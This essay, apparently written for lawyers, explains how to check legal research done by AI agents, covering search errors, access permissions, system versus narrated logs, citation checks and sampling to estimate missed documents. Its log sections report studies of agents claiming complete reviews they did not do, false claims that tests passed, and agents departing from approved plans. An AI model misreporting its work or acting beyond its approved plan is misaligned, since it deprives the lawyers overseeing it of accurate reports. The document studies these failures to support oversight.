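Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, examined 137 reviews from January 2018 that gave a complete PubMed search. They found errors in 92.7% of the searches, but that figure includes redundant terms, which don't make a search miss studies. A more useful figure is the 78.1% with errors that lower recall. The researchers tested the effect of these errors only on selected examples, so the number of relevant studies the 137 searches missed is unknown.

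The most common error was a missing synonym, in 54.0% of searches, followed by missing variants of a word, in 49.6%. Only 1.5% misused a Boolean operator, compared with 19.0% in an earlier study by Sampson and McGowan. Wong and colleagues found errors in syntax or operators in 48 of 83 reports that manufacturers had sent to NICE, the British health-assessment body. The rate evidently depends on who wrote the searches and what the researchers counted.

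A human reviewer's time is better spent checking the free-text terms than the operators, because software can find an unclosed bracket, but finding a missing synonym takes someone who knows the field. In the survey by McGowan and colleagues, 77% of specialists gave operator mistakes the top rating for harm to recall, while 49% gave that rating to faults in the free-text terms. Their concern about operators is reasonable, since one misplaced AND can ruin a whole search.

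Salvador-Oliván and colleagues also had to exclude 205 reviews that reported only their search concepts or a list of terms. Nobody could have repeated or checked those searches, and the same is true of a search that an agent's plan describes only in general language.

McGowan and colleagues collected evidence that review improves searches. Spry and colleagues compared 47 reviewed searches with their earlier, unreviewed versions, and in 20 of them (43%) the reviewed version found additional relevant studies. Revelo and Paynter compared the checklist with free-form comments on 25 planned reviews. Reviewers who used the checklist made more recommendations, caught more specific errors and took less time, usually two hours or less.

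Yet 97% of the searchers in that second study changed nothing in response to the comments. Most had finished the search, and often the entire review, before the comments arrived. McGowan and colleagues recommend reviewing the query for the main database before anyone adapts it for the others. An agent can finish its run in ten minutes, so comments will nearly always come too late unless the agent has to wait for them.

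Two hours is also far too long to spend on every routine question. An office that handles the same kind of dispute each week could spend the two hours once on a standard plan, then check only what the agent changes for each new client.

### Queries written by language models

In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write queries for medical topics that already had queries written by specialists. On the main collection of about 70 topics, the specialists' queries had an average recall of 84%. The best combination of model and prompt, which used OpenAI's o1, reached 65%. With the simplest prompt, recall ranged from 4% for the weakest model to 43% for o1.

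The models wrote narrower queries than the specialists. About 11% of the results from o1's best queries were relevant, compared with 2% for the specialists, who were willing to look through nearly fifty results for each useful one. When an agent gives a lawyer a short, relevant list, its query may also have been narrow and missed other relevant results.

On a second collection of 40 topics, GPT-3.5 reached at most 31% recall when asked directly for a query. Recall rose to 64% when Wang and colleagues had it build the query step by step from a study already known to be relevant, but less than 1% of the results were then useful. The gain depended on choosing a good example study. A lawyer who already knows one decision on the point should include it in the instructions.

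In *AutoBool*, the same group (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 more recent reviews. Average recall was 25% to 44% for GPT-4o, depending on the prompt, and 52% to 69% for o3. They also trained a much smaller model by rewarding it for queries that found relevant studies, and it reached 70%. The queries were unreliable even with o3's best prompt, when only 45% of them found more than 80% of the relevant studies. At least 98% of the queries from GPT-4o and o3 ran without error, so running without error is no evidence that a query finds the relevant studies. True recall may differ somewhat, because the researchers counted every PubMed article cited in a review's results section as relevant.

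In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser (2026) split the task into a chain of prompts and reports a more favourable figure, an average recall of 0.9. Nasser tested the method on a subset of one dataset, so similar recall can't be assumed elsewhere. The result fits the other evidence that how people ask for a query matters about as much as which model they use.

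GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are all well over a year old, and newer models probably write better queries, just as o3 wrote better ones than GPT-4o. These tests also scored only one query per topic, while an agent can read the results and search again. That should help with missing synonyms, but it will not help if the plan leaves out a court.

### How far the medical evidence applies to law

The PRESS checklist applies to legal research better than the percentages do. Lawyers also turn a question into search terms, choose sources and set limits, and they can make the same mistakes at each step. McGowan and colleagues say that PRESS was designed for any important search and drew on every field of library science. But it seems to have been used only in health research, so there is no record of legal use to compare with.

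The percentages come from databases that work differently from legal ones. A PubMed query mostly searches titles, abstracts and subject headings, whereas a legal query usually searches the full text of decisions. A long decision may use several words for the same thing, so leaving one synonym out of a legal query may matter less, but irrelevant matches are likely to be more common. Citations also link legal decisions more closely than they link medical papers. But missing one controlling decision may lead a lawyer to the opposite of the correct answer, whereas a medical review that misses five trials out of fifty may still reach about the same average.

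Test data is also scarce outside medicine. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) introduced a set of 1,212 reviews with their original queries and described it as the first large collection of its kind in the field. A legal equivalent would pair lawyers' questions with queries and a full list of the relevant authorities, which is expensive to produce.

Semantic search is harder to review because its queries have no operators to inspect. The reviewer can check the wording, the filters and the cap on results, but can't tell from the query why one decision ranked above another. For an important question, she can also ask for a Boolean query and compare the two lists of results.

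### Settings in software and settings in a prompt

A user can tell an agent to search only Pennsylvania decisions, or the software can attach a Pennsylvania filter to every query the agent sends. The two may look identical in a plan, but only the filter applies every time, because the model may overlook an instruction in its prompt fifty queries later or interpret it more loosely than the user intended.

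Research on medical queries suggests that checking a query before it runs can improve recall. Staudinger and colleagues had published much worse results for model-written queries than an earlier study, partly because they ran the queries unchecked. Wang and colleagues repeated the work in 2025 with software that checked whether each query had unclosed brackets or misplaced operators, and whether it returned a plausible number of results. If a query failed, the model had to write another, up to 20 times. With the same model and the same plain prompt, recall was 34%, against 8% in the unchecked version. Other details differed between the studies, but Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to invalid queries that returned nothing.

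Software can also enforce a mistake. If it blocks every decision from before 2010, the agent in the Ohio example cannot recover by following a citation to the leading case from 1995. So it makes sense to enforce the settings nobody should need to change during a run, such as which files the agent may open, whether a query includes unpublished decisions, and whether the system records each query as sent. Search terms and dates are better left in the approved plan, with a rule that the agent must ask before narrowing them.

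A reviewer can test whether a search limit is enforced by asking the agent to fetch a known decision from outside it. If the agent retrieves the decision, the limit is only an instruction that the agent can fail to follow.

### Client facts in queries, and files from other matters

A query can disclose confidential information because it leaves the firm. In the Pennsylvania example, the approved terms reveal nothing about the client. An agent that has read her file might add the employer's name, the town and the month she resigned to get closer matches. The database company would then receive those facts, and so would a search engine if the agent searched the open web. Even with the names removed, the remaining facts may identify her if they are unusual.

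National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from Filevine, which sells software to law firms, advises firms to keep all agent work inside a private environment and to ban public AI tools for personal information. This advice is sensible but incomplete. A private environment protects the files and the model's working text, but not a query that the agent sends to an outside database.

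A stronger arrangement splits the work between two agents. The first reads the client's file and writes a neutral legal question, which a person approves. The second, which has no access to the file, then runs the search. The search loses some precision because the second agent can't use details that the question leaves out. For most research, though, the legal categories are enough, since details such as the name of the town rarely affect a decision.

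Permissions determine whether an agent working on one matter can read files from another. A firm may act for two competitors, or may have promised to keep one team's files from another. In *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings* (Butler, 2026), Ankita Upadhyay of Thomson Reuters warns that a single wrong permission can let an agent read privileged material (communications that the law protects from disclosure) and carry it into other matters. Upadhyay adds that this often happens silently and repeatedly until somebody discovers it. An employee who opened the wrong file might notice the client's name and stop, but an agent may use the file like any other source.

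The agent should therefore run under an account limited to the one matter, so that the document system itself blocks access to other files. Telling the agent to use only this client's documents is not enough. Before the first run, the reviewer can ask the agent to list the files it can open. Butler's article also recommends logging each agent's permissions, which would at least let the firm work out afterwards what a wrong setting exposed.

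### When a changed plan needs fresh approval

During a run, an agent learns things that nobody knew when the lawyer approved the plan, so some changes to the plan are desirable. The National Law Review article compares the agent to a building foreman who has to pour a foundation by Friday. The concrete truck can't come until Monday, so he hires another crew at a 50% premium without asking. Similarly, a search agent that can't reach the approved database might turn to the open web to finish on time.

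*ScholarQuest* has a workable rule for telling small changes from large ones. Rewording a search question for clarity doesn't make it a new question. A substantive change to the criteria for including or excluding papers creates a new version, and the reviewers must then recheck the papers it affects. Under PRESS, a second review may also be needed if the scope or question changes, the search moves to a complex new interface, or the first reviewer required revisions.

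For legal research, the agent should stop and ask when it wants to:

- change the legal question, or assume a fact that the client did not give;
- drop a court or a source, or add a date limit or an exclusion;
- carry on without a source that failed to respond;
- send queries to a source that nobody approved, or open files from another matter;
- finish before it has met the stopping rule, for instance because time ran out.

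The agent can go ahead without asking when it adds a synonym, follows a citation or reads further down a list, as long as the log records the step. People who have to approve every synonym soon stop reading the requests. The agent should run a broader query alongside the approved one, because even a harmless-looking addition can change the ranking and push relevant decisions below the cap.

If the lawyer approves a new version, the agent also has to reconsider what it did under the old one. Suppose it rejected thirty decisions as irrelevant because they concerned dismissals, and the lawyer then widens the question to include dismissals. The agent needs to review those thirty decisions again, because it will miss them if it continues from where it stopped.

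Not every product enforces these rules. LexisNexis's assistant, for example, can redo its work after the user has approved the plan. With such a product, the reviewer has to keep a copy of the approved plan and compare it with the queries in the search log, if the product provides a log that shows them.

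## Checking the finished research

After a run, the reviewer can compare what the agent did with the approved plan, provided she has a reliable record of it. Vendors use "log" for two different records. Ordinary software writes a system log, adding an entry each time the agent sends a query or opens a decision. The agent's language model writes a narrated log, its own account of the work.

Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like* calls the Deep Research log a "detailed audit trail", but all the contents the company lists could come from a narrated log. A reviewer can find out which kind of log a product offers by asking for the exact text of one query and the number of decisions that matched it.

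### Why the agent's own account is weaker evidence

A model writes a narrated log the same way it writes the rest of its report, so the log can contain the same kinds of error. The best measurements of this come from programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's plan, the system log and the agent's final report across 5,851 sessions in which developers used AI agents to write software. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions.

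That figure is less worrying than it looks, because any summary leaves most things out. For a lawyer who has approved a search plan, it matters more that agents dropped an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. If legal agents do the same, a reviewer who reads only the narrated log may believe the agent followed her plan when it had abandoned it.

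Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so this result doesn't prove that particular statements were false. When they checked individual claims by hand, though, they found clear examples of false ones, including an agent's report that all tests had passed when its log contained no test run.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran an experiment closer to legal review. They had twelve models examine sets of files in tasks such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and used system logs to see which files each agent opened. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though every set was small enough for the model to read in full. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did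 not mention the unopened files.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The test was lenient, since an agent got credit for a whole file if it saw one distinctive line. But Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so agents probably overclaim less often on easy work.

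Users also report this problem outside experiments. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of agent failures, 10.3% of the reports concerned an agent that had misdescribed its own actions. The figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary runs. None of this research covers legal searches, but "I searched all three appeal courts" is the same kind of claim as "I read every file", and a reviewer can check both against a system log.

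A narrated log is still worth having, because a system log can't explain why the agent did something.

| | System log | Narrated log |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Exact text, database, filters and time | Why the agent chose those words |
| Results | Total matches, how many reached the agent, and which decisions they were | Why it rejected decisions that looked relevant |
| Reading | Which decisions it opened, and how much of each | What it took from each one |
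| Problems | Errors, time-outs and empty results | What it assumed or tried instead |
| End of the run | The last query, and any limit the agent hit | Why it judged the search complete |

The log should record the number of matches because small differences in how a search is run can change it greatly. Susan Nevelow Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, describes a Westlaw search that returned 2,920 cases when the user chose the court first and four when she applied the filters afterwards. The log should also include the list of cases, since it may be impossible to reproduce later. When Mart repeated a 2013 Lexis Advance search in 2016, seven of the top ten cases were new, although all seven had been in the database the first time.

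The Vanderbilt guide *Legal Research* recommends that lawyers also keep their own record, partly to distinguish what the AI suggested from what they have verified. If the product supplies only a narrated log, the reviewer can run the most important queries herself and save the results in her own record.

### Warning signs in the log

Suppose the legal aid lawyer in Pennsylvania lets the agent run her corrected plan. The report concludes that no Pennsylvania decision deals with a worker who resigned after losing nearly half her hours. The system log contains five queries. (The log and its numbers are invented.)

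| Query | Courts | Matches | Sent to the agent | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The approved query | Supreme, Superior, Commonwealth | 1,140 | 50 | 9 |
| 2. "necessitous and compelling" AND "reduction in hours" | Supreme, Superior | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3. "necessitous and compelling" AND "reduced hours" | Supreme, Superior | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 4. "necessitous and compelling" AND "hours reduced" | Supreme, Superior | 6 | 6 | 0 |
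| 5. "necessitous and compelling" AND "hours cut in half" | Supreme, Superior, Commonwealth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lawyer can see four faults here within a minute or two, though the report mentions none of them:

- Query 5 found nothing, and the agent took this to mean that no such decision exists. It shows only that no decision in the database uses that exact phrase.
- Queries 2 to 4 left out the Commonwealth Court, which hears these appeals.
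- Those same queries are nearly identical, so they amount to one search.
- Query 1 had 1,140 matches, but the agent received only the first 50. The plan told it to read on until it had seen 20 irrelevant results in a row.

Other researchers have seen agents treat a failed search as proof that nothing exists. *SciExplore* (2026), a test of agents that search scientific sources, describes one looking for mutations in a gene linked to protein deposits in the brain. It saw no direct match on the first page of results, concluded that there was no evidence and stopped. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) reports models that gave up after a few failed searches and would not resume even when told to continue. These are individual cases involving older models, so they don't show how common the fault is now. After a failed search, a careful report would state that the listed queries, in the listed databases,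 found no decision on the point.

Semantic search creates the opposite problem. It nearly always returns something, because it ranks whatever the database holds. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when search results are useless. They removed every passage containing the answer to any of 557 general-knowledge questions from a search index of Wikipedia, then had agents search it. Their index ranked passages by keywords, but it also returned its best matches, however poor.

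When its searches returned useless results, Claude Opus 5.5 responded that it did not know on only about 1% of the questions. It answered about 41% correctly from memory, and up to half of its answers were wrong. When the researchers replaced the useless results with a message that the search had found nothing reliable, two smaller Qwen models nearly always stopped and responded that they did not know, but Opus 5.5 did so only about 4% of the time. Search-R1, a model trained to search, often wrote in its reasoning that it had found information when it had received only these messages.

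In legal work, a reviewer can check that every authority in the report also appears in the log, either in a list of results or in a decision the agent opened. If an authority appears in neither, the agent probably supplied it from memory. It may still be real and relevant, but the search did not find it.

Repeated queries are common. *QREF* (2026) examined 1,992 batches of queries from the search agent WebSailor and found at least one fault, such as vague wording or near-identical searches, in 47% of them. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 830 questions for which people had already marked the relevant documents. The most accurate agent answered 74% correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate answered 38% correctly with a median of 33. The more accurate agents repeated searches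 far less. In failed runs, the agent usually stopped finding new relevant documents early on and kept searching without finding the rest.

If the last ten queries in a log found nothing new, the agent may have found everything, or it may have run much the same search ten times. The reviewer has to compare the wording and filters of the late queries with those of the earlier ones, because a query that finds nothing new is evidence of a complete search only if it could have returned decisions that the earlier ones couldn't.

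The log may also contain a relevant decision that the agent retrieved but ignored. For five of the six agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested, between 52% and 64% of wrong answers came from runs that never retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes only 22.8% of failures to missing evidence. The two studies used different agents and classified failures differently, so the proportion for legal work is unknown. But both found many failures in which the agent had the evidence and misused it. It is therefore worth skimming the names and summaries of the decisions that the agent never opened.

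The reviewer should also do a quick check of dates and sources. *LifeSearch* (2026) reports that agents sometimes used current information when the task set an earlier cut-off. For the Pennsylvania client, who resigned in March 2024, the reviewer should check which version of the statute the agent fetched. She should also check where it searched. In the legal research benchmark by Drozdov and colleagues, agents averaged 26 web searches per question and only 11 searches of case law.

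A second model can help a lawyer read a long log, but it needs something to compare the log with. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that looks for faults such as stopping early or repeating a query. That model also receives the correct answer, which a lawyer doesn't have. She can at least give her model the approved plan and ask it to list every departure from it.

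### Looking for missed authorities

A clean log shows that the agent followed the plan, but to find out whether the plan missed any authorities, the reviewer has to look for them another way. It makes sense to start with the easiest test and stop if it reveals a fault, since she will then have to correct the search and run it again.

The easiest test is for the lawyer to look in the report for a relevant case that she already knew about but did not give the agent. A lawyer who knows two good cases should put one in the instructions and hold the other back. If she knows none, she may find one in a practice guide or an old memo. If the held-back case is missing from the report, she can find the reason in the log. The fix depends on whether no query matched the case, it ranked below the cap, or the agent read it and rejected it.

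Failing this test tells her more than passing it. A search with a recall of 60% still has a 60% chance of finding any one relevant case. The chance that it finds five out of five is much smaller, if each is equally easy to find:

$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%$$

A search with 90% recall would pass the five-case test 59% of the time. The cases a lawyer already knows are often the famous ones, which are easier to find than the rest, so passing is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

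Next, the reviewer can follow citations backward, by checking which authorities a decision cites, and forward, by using a citator to find later decisions that cite it. The newest decision in the report is a good place to start going backward, because a recent court has often collected the earlier cases, and the oldest is a good place to start going forward. If two or three decisions lead only to authorities that the agent has already found, that is reassuring. But this test works badly when courts have developed two separate lines of cases that don't cite each other, which is where a conflict is most likely to go unnoticed.

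The third test is an independent search with different words. The reviewer should write it from the client's facts before she studies the agent's queries, or she will tend to borrow their vocabulary. Running the same agent again is a poor substitute. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compared the queries from five separate runs on each question. On two sets of questions, the average overlap was still above 0.54 in the third round of searching, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The runs diverged more on another set, so a second run can find new material, but it should not count as an independent search.

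The fourth and usually most expensive test is to repeat the search in another database. Mart's study is the main evidence that this is worthwhile. She ran 50 keyword searches in Casetext, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Lexis Advance, Ravel and Westlaw. Each search used the same words and covered the same court's published decisions in all six databases, so the material searched was almost identical. Research assistants examined the top ten results of each search in each database, 3,000 in all.

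On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten, and another 25% appeared in two. According to the article's introduction, about 7% appeared in all six, but Mart's summary in the ABA Journal gives that figure for cases that appeared in five or six. Lexis Advance and Westlaw, the two oldest services, overlapped by 28%.

Many of the cases that only one database found were irrelevant. Westlaw did best, and 67% of its top ten results were relevant overall, but only 33% of the cases that it alone found were relevant. For Lexis Advance, the figures were 57% and 20%. Searching a second database therefore adds some relevant cases, but the reviewer also has to read many irrelevant ones.

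The study shows that the databases rank the same decisions differently, not that each lacks most of what the others hold. A case ranked third on Westlaw might have been fifteenth on Lexis Advance, where Mart's assistants would not have counted it. Anyone who read the first hundred results would probably have seen much more overlap, but an agent that reads only the first ten has the same problem that she measured.

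The percentages are old, and the companies have changed their search software since 2017. The assistants also agreed only moderately about which cases were relevant. They worked from single, fairly simple searches, which Mart expected a real researcher to refine. I expect an agent that sends many queries to depend less on any one ranking, but the study can't show how much less.

LawNext reports that three law librarians put three questions to AI research tools from LexisNexis, Westlaw and vLex in early 2025. One question was whether employees can sue under a new California law on leave after a reproductive loss. The vLex tool found a relevant regulation that the other two had missed, and reached the opposite conclusion. The librarians did not decide which answer was right, but a disagreement like this shows a reviewer which point she needs to research by hand.

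### Estimating how many authorities are still missing

The results of two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many relevant authorities exist. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of relevant authorities that each search found, and the overlap is the number that both found, then:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{\text{overlap}}$$

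Suppose the agent found 18 relevant authorities, the reviewer's own search found 15, and 12 were in both lists. The agent found 12 of the reviewer's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the relevant authorities, the total is 18 / 0.8, or 22.5. The two searches together found 21, so perhaps one or two are still missing.

Now suppose that the lists shared only six authorities. The agent found just 40% of what the reviewer found, and the estimate doubles:

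$$\frac{18 \times 15}{12} = 22.5 \qquad \frac{18 \times 15}{6} = 45$$

The two searches together found 27 authorities this time, so about 18 may be missing. The reviewer has more authorities than in the first case, but much less reason to stop.

The method assumes that finding an authority in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Legal searches rarely meet this condition, because some decisions are easy for everyone to find. Imagine that 40 authorities matter. Each search has an 80% chance of finding any of the 20 easy ones, which use the standard words, and a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. On average each search finds 18 authorities, and 13 of them are in both lists:

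$$\frac{18 \times 18}{13} \approx 25$$

The searches together found 23, so the estimated number missing is about two, but the actual number is 17. The more alike the searches are, the larger the underestimate. If both exclude unpublished decisions, the estimate omits those decisions too.

A reassuring estimate therefore deserves less trust than a worrying one. The exception is when the two searches are designed to cover different ground, such as federal and state courts. They should then overlap little, and the estimate will be too high. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. In the second example, one fewer shared authority would have raised it from 45 to 54.

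The reviewer should apply the same standard of relevance to both lists, and check that she hasn't counted one decision twice because it has two citations. She should also look at what the second search added. Five more decisions that repeat a settled rule may change nothing, while one controlling decision that goes the other way changes the answer. (Random sampling, which works well for the documents in a lawsuit, is less practical here because relevant decisions are so rare in a case-law database.)

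### Checking the authorities cited

The reviewer can now check the authorities in the report. The checks below run roughly from quickest to slowest, and each depends on the ones before it. For example, the reviewer confirms that a case exists before looking for a quotation in it.

| Check | What the reviewer does | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks up the citation in a legal database | There is no such decision |
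| Name and citation | Compares the parties, court and year | The citation leads to a different case |
| Page | Turns to the page cited | The page discusses another point |
| Quotation | Compares the words, and sees who wrote them | The words are missing, or come from a judge who disagreed with the result |
| Holding | Reads enough to see what the court decided, and on what facts | The case went the other way |
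| Later treatment | Reads the citator's entries on the point cited | A later court has overruled or narrowed the decision |

The reviewer should check the case name separately, because a model can attach an invented name to a real citation and the link can still open. The reviewer should also read any words that a quotation leaves out, since they may include a "not".

Reading for the holding takes the longest, and it is the check a hurried reviewer is most likely to skimp on. In *Farris*, the brief cited a real decision for the opposite of its result, which the first two checks would not have revealed. *Legal Research* also tells lawyers to confirm that the authority binds the court hearing the case. A decision from another state may be real, accurately quoted and still good law, but the court does not have to follow it.

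Checking how later courts treated a decision comes last because the reviewer first has to know which point she is relying on. A citator may flag a decision because a later court rejected a different part of it, and she can still cite it with care. The lack of a flag doesn't prove that the point is still valid, either. The abortion-law answer described earlier cited a decision that was still good law, but for a test the Supreme Court had abandoned. Thomson Reuters sells an AI feature, KeyCite Overruling Risk, that flags points that may rest on an overruled decision, but it publishes no error rate with its description of the feature.

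The reviewer should repeat the citator check on the day of filing, because a report that was correct three weeks earlier may be out of date. Thomson Reuters says that a case's direct history (what happened to the same case on appeal) appears within 24 hours after a reported opinion reaches Westlaw.

Anything that goes to a court needs these checks on every citation. Assume that each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. (The 2% is an illustration and not a measured rate.) The chance that a filing with 20 citations contains at least one error is:

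$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

If each citation independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a brief with 50 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Checking a sample does little to reduce the risk. If one of 20 citations is wrong and the reviewer checks five at random, she has a 25% chance of catching it. A sample can help estimate how often a tool makes mistakes, but the lawyer who signs a brief needs to know whether that brief contains one.

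Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misunderstands an issue may misdescribe several cases on it. For the same average error rate, more filings would have no errors, but the faulty ones would have more. One bad citation is therefore a reason to recheck everything on the same issue, including citations that have already passed.

The reviewer can reduce the work by cutting citations the argument doesn't need before she starts checking. In the benchmark by Drozdov and colleagues, the attorneys' model answers cited an average of 6.2 sources, and most of the AI models cited more. With six citations and the same assumed error rate, the chance of at least one error falls to about 11%. If anyone later asks the agent to polish the text, the reviewer has to compare the citations and quotations with the version she checked.

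## Measuring what a search of a large document collection missed

Random sampling works well on the documents in a lawsuit, though it is of little use in a case-law database. In a US civil case, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. This process, called discovery, can mean searching millions of emails.

Discovery has the most developed answer to how much checking is enough, partly because the two sides don't trust each other. The searching party might prefer not to find the damaging documents, its opponent wants proof that it looked, and a judge can decide what proof is adequate. The material also suits measurement because the collection is fixed, the searching party holds all of it, and relevant documents are often common enough for a sample of one or two thousand to contain some.

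### What the lawyers believed they had found

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the classic measurement of what such a search misses. It studied the defence of a large corporate lawsuit, in which the lawyers had just under 40,000 documents in an IBM search system. The two lawyers who led the defence wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into queries. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. The lawyers had stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard.

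Blair and Maron worked out recall for 40 of the requests. It averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Precision averaged 79%, so about four in five of the documents the lawyers read were relevant, and the lawyers saw no sign that the search had missed most of the relevant ones.

To find the missed documents, Blair and Maron took random samples from the parts of the database where they expected to find some. They gave the samples to the lawyers as ordinary search results, so the lawyers judged the documents without knowing where they came from. Sampling the whole database was impractical because, for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. They counted only the misses in the parts they sampled, so the true recall was probably below 20%.

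The searches failed mainly because people use different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" with the relevant names. People who blamed somebody for the accident used that word, but those involved wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with "we all know why we're here". For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They found four other names for one technical system, spent more than 40 hours on it, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

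The size of the collection made this worse. A single common word could return over 10,000 documents, so the searchers added further words with AND until the list was short enough to read. Suppose a query joins five words. For each word, there is a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of it and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. If all these chances are independent, the query will find less than 3% of the relevant documents:

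$$0.7^{10} \approx 2.8\%$$

Relevant words tend to appear together, so real queries do better than this, but the effect is in the same direction. Having the lawyers search for themselves didn't clearly help either. On five requests, their recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These percentages come from one case and a keyword system that is four decades old. A language model would probably recognise an "unfortunate situation" as an accident. The lawyers' mistake about how much they had found is more likely to recur, because it didn't depend on the software. They judged how complete the search was from the documents they had received, and an agent does much the same when it decides it has searched enough.

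### Sampling the discards

Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. A party can get a rough estimate of what one search missed far more cheaply by sampling the discard set (lawyers also call it the null set), which is the documents that the search or classifier set aside as not relevant. The share of the discard set that is actually relevant is the elusion rate.

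Suppose a company has collected 100,000 documents for a lawsuit. Its software discards 92,000 of them, and reviewers read the other 8,000 and find 6,000 relevant. (The numbers are invented.) The company then takes these steps:

1. It saves a list of the 92,000 discards, so that nobody can change the set later.
2. Software picks 1,500 of them at random, with an equal chance for each. A sample from the top of a ranked list, or of documents that look typical, would make the calculation meaningless.
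3. A lawyer who knows the case reads the 1,500, mixed with documents from the other pile. She doesn't know which are which, because people who expect to see irrelevant documents tend to find them irrelevant.
4. The company counts the discards that she marked as relevant. There are 12.

The rest is arithmetic:

$$\text{elusion rate} = \frac{12}{1{,}500} = 0.8\% \qquad \text{missed} \approx 0.008 \times 92{,}000 = 736$$

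$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{6{,}000}{6{,}000 + 736} \approx 89\%$$

Another random sample might have contained 8 relevant documents, or 17. A 95% range allows for this variation. It comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value at least 95 times in 100. Here the range for the elusion rate is about 0.4% to 1.4%, which corresponds to roughly 380 to 1,280 missed documents and a recall between 82% and 94%. If the company had promised its opponent a recall of 85%, this sample would not show whether it had kept the promise.

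The range treats the 6,000 as exact and covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't account for mistakes by the person who reads the sample. If she had overlooked six more relevant documents, the best estimate would be 84%.

She should also read the 12 closely to see what they have in common. If eight of them use a code name that nobody had searched for, the company can search for it and recover many of the 736. It then needs a fresh sample, because removing those documents changes the discard set. Unlike the estimate from two searches of a case-law database, sampling the discard set doesn't require independent searches.

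### How large a sample, and what it means to find nothing

People usually choose a sample size with a formula for the margin of error. For 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points either way:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

The size of the collection hardly affects how many documents need to be sampled, as long as the sample is random. A discard set of 92,000 documents requires a sample of about 2,340, and one of three million requires 2,399.

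A margin of two points either way would be too wide to be useful around an elusion rate of 0.8%, since 2.8% of 92,000 is nearly 2,600 documents. The formula avoids this problem because its two 0.5s assume the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. Near 0.8%, the sample of 2,400 has a real margin of about 0.4 points. But somebody who puts an expected rate of 1% into the formula will get a sample of 95 documents, which technically meets the same standard but is nearly worthless. It is safer for an agreement to state the number of documents to sample.

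A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If the company had sampled 6,000 discards and found 48 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 89%, and the range would shrink to between 86% and 92%. At fifty documents an hour, reviewing that sample would take a lawyer 120 hours instead of 30. Whether the narrower range is worth the money depends on what is at stake, and is part of deciding when to stop searching.

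If the sample contains no relevant documents, the elusion rate could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is three divided by the sample size. It comes from asking how high the rate could be before an empty sample became a 5% fluke:

$$(1 - p)^{1{,}500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{1{,}500} = 0.2\%$$

For the company, that would mean at most about 184 missed documents and a recall of at least 97%. Finding no relevant documents in a sample of only 100 is weak evidence, because the elusion rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 2,760 missed documents and a recall as low as 68%.

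### What a low elusion rate can hide

Even a low elusion rate, such as 0.8%, means little without the number of relevant documents found. The table changes only the number found and keeps the discard set at 92,000 documents.

| Relevant documents found | Recall at 0.8% elusion | Recall at 3% elusion |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 89% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 42% |
| 600 | 45% | 18% |

When relevant documents are rare, even a useless search has a low elusion rate. If 0.8% of a collection is relevant, software that discards everything has an elusion rate of 0.8% and a recall of zero. So a reviewer who receives only an elusion rate should ask for the size of the discard set and the number of relevant documents found.

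The estimate also ignores documents that never reached the search. Suppose the company chose its 100,000 documents by running search terms across a much larger store of email, and the terms caught 80% of the relevant messages. The recall of the whole process is then about 71%, though the sample shows 89%:

$$0.80 \times 0.89 \approx 71\%$$

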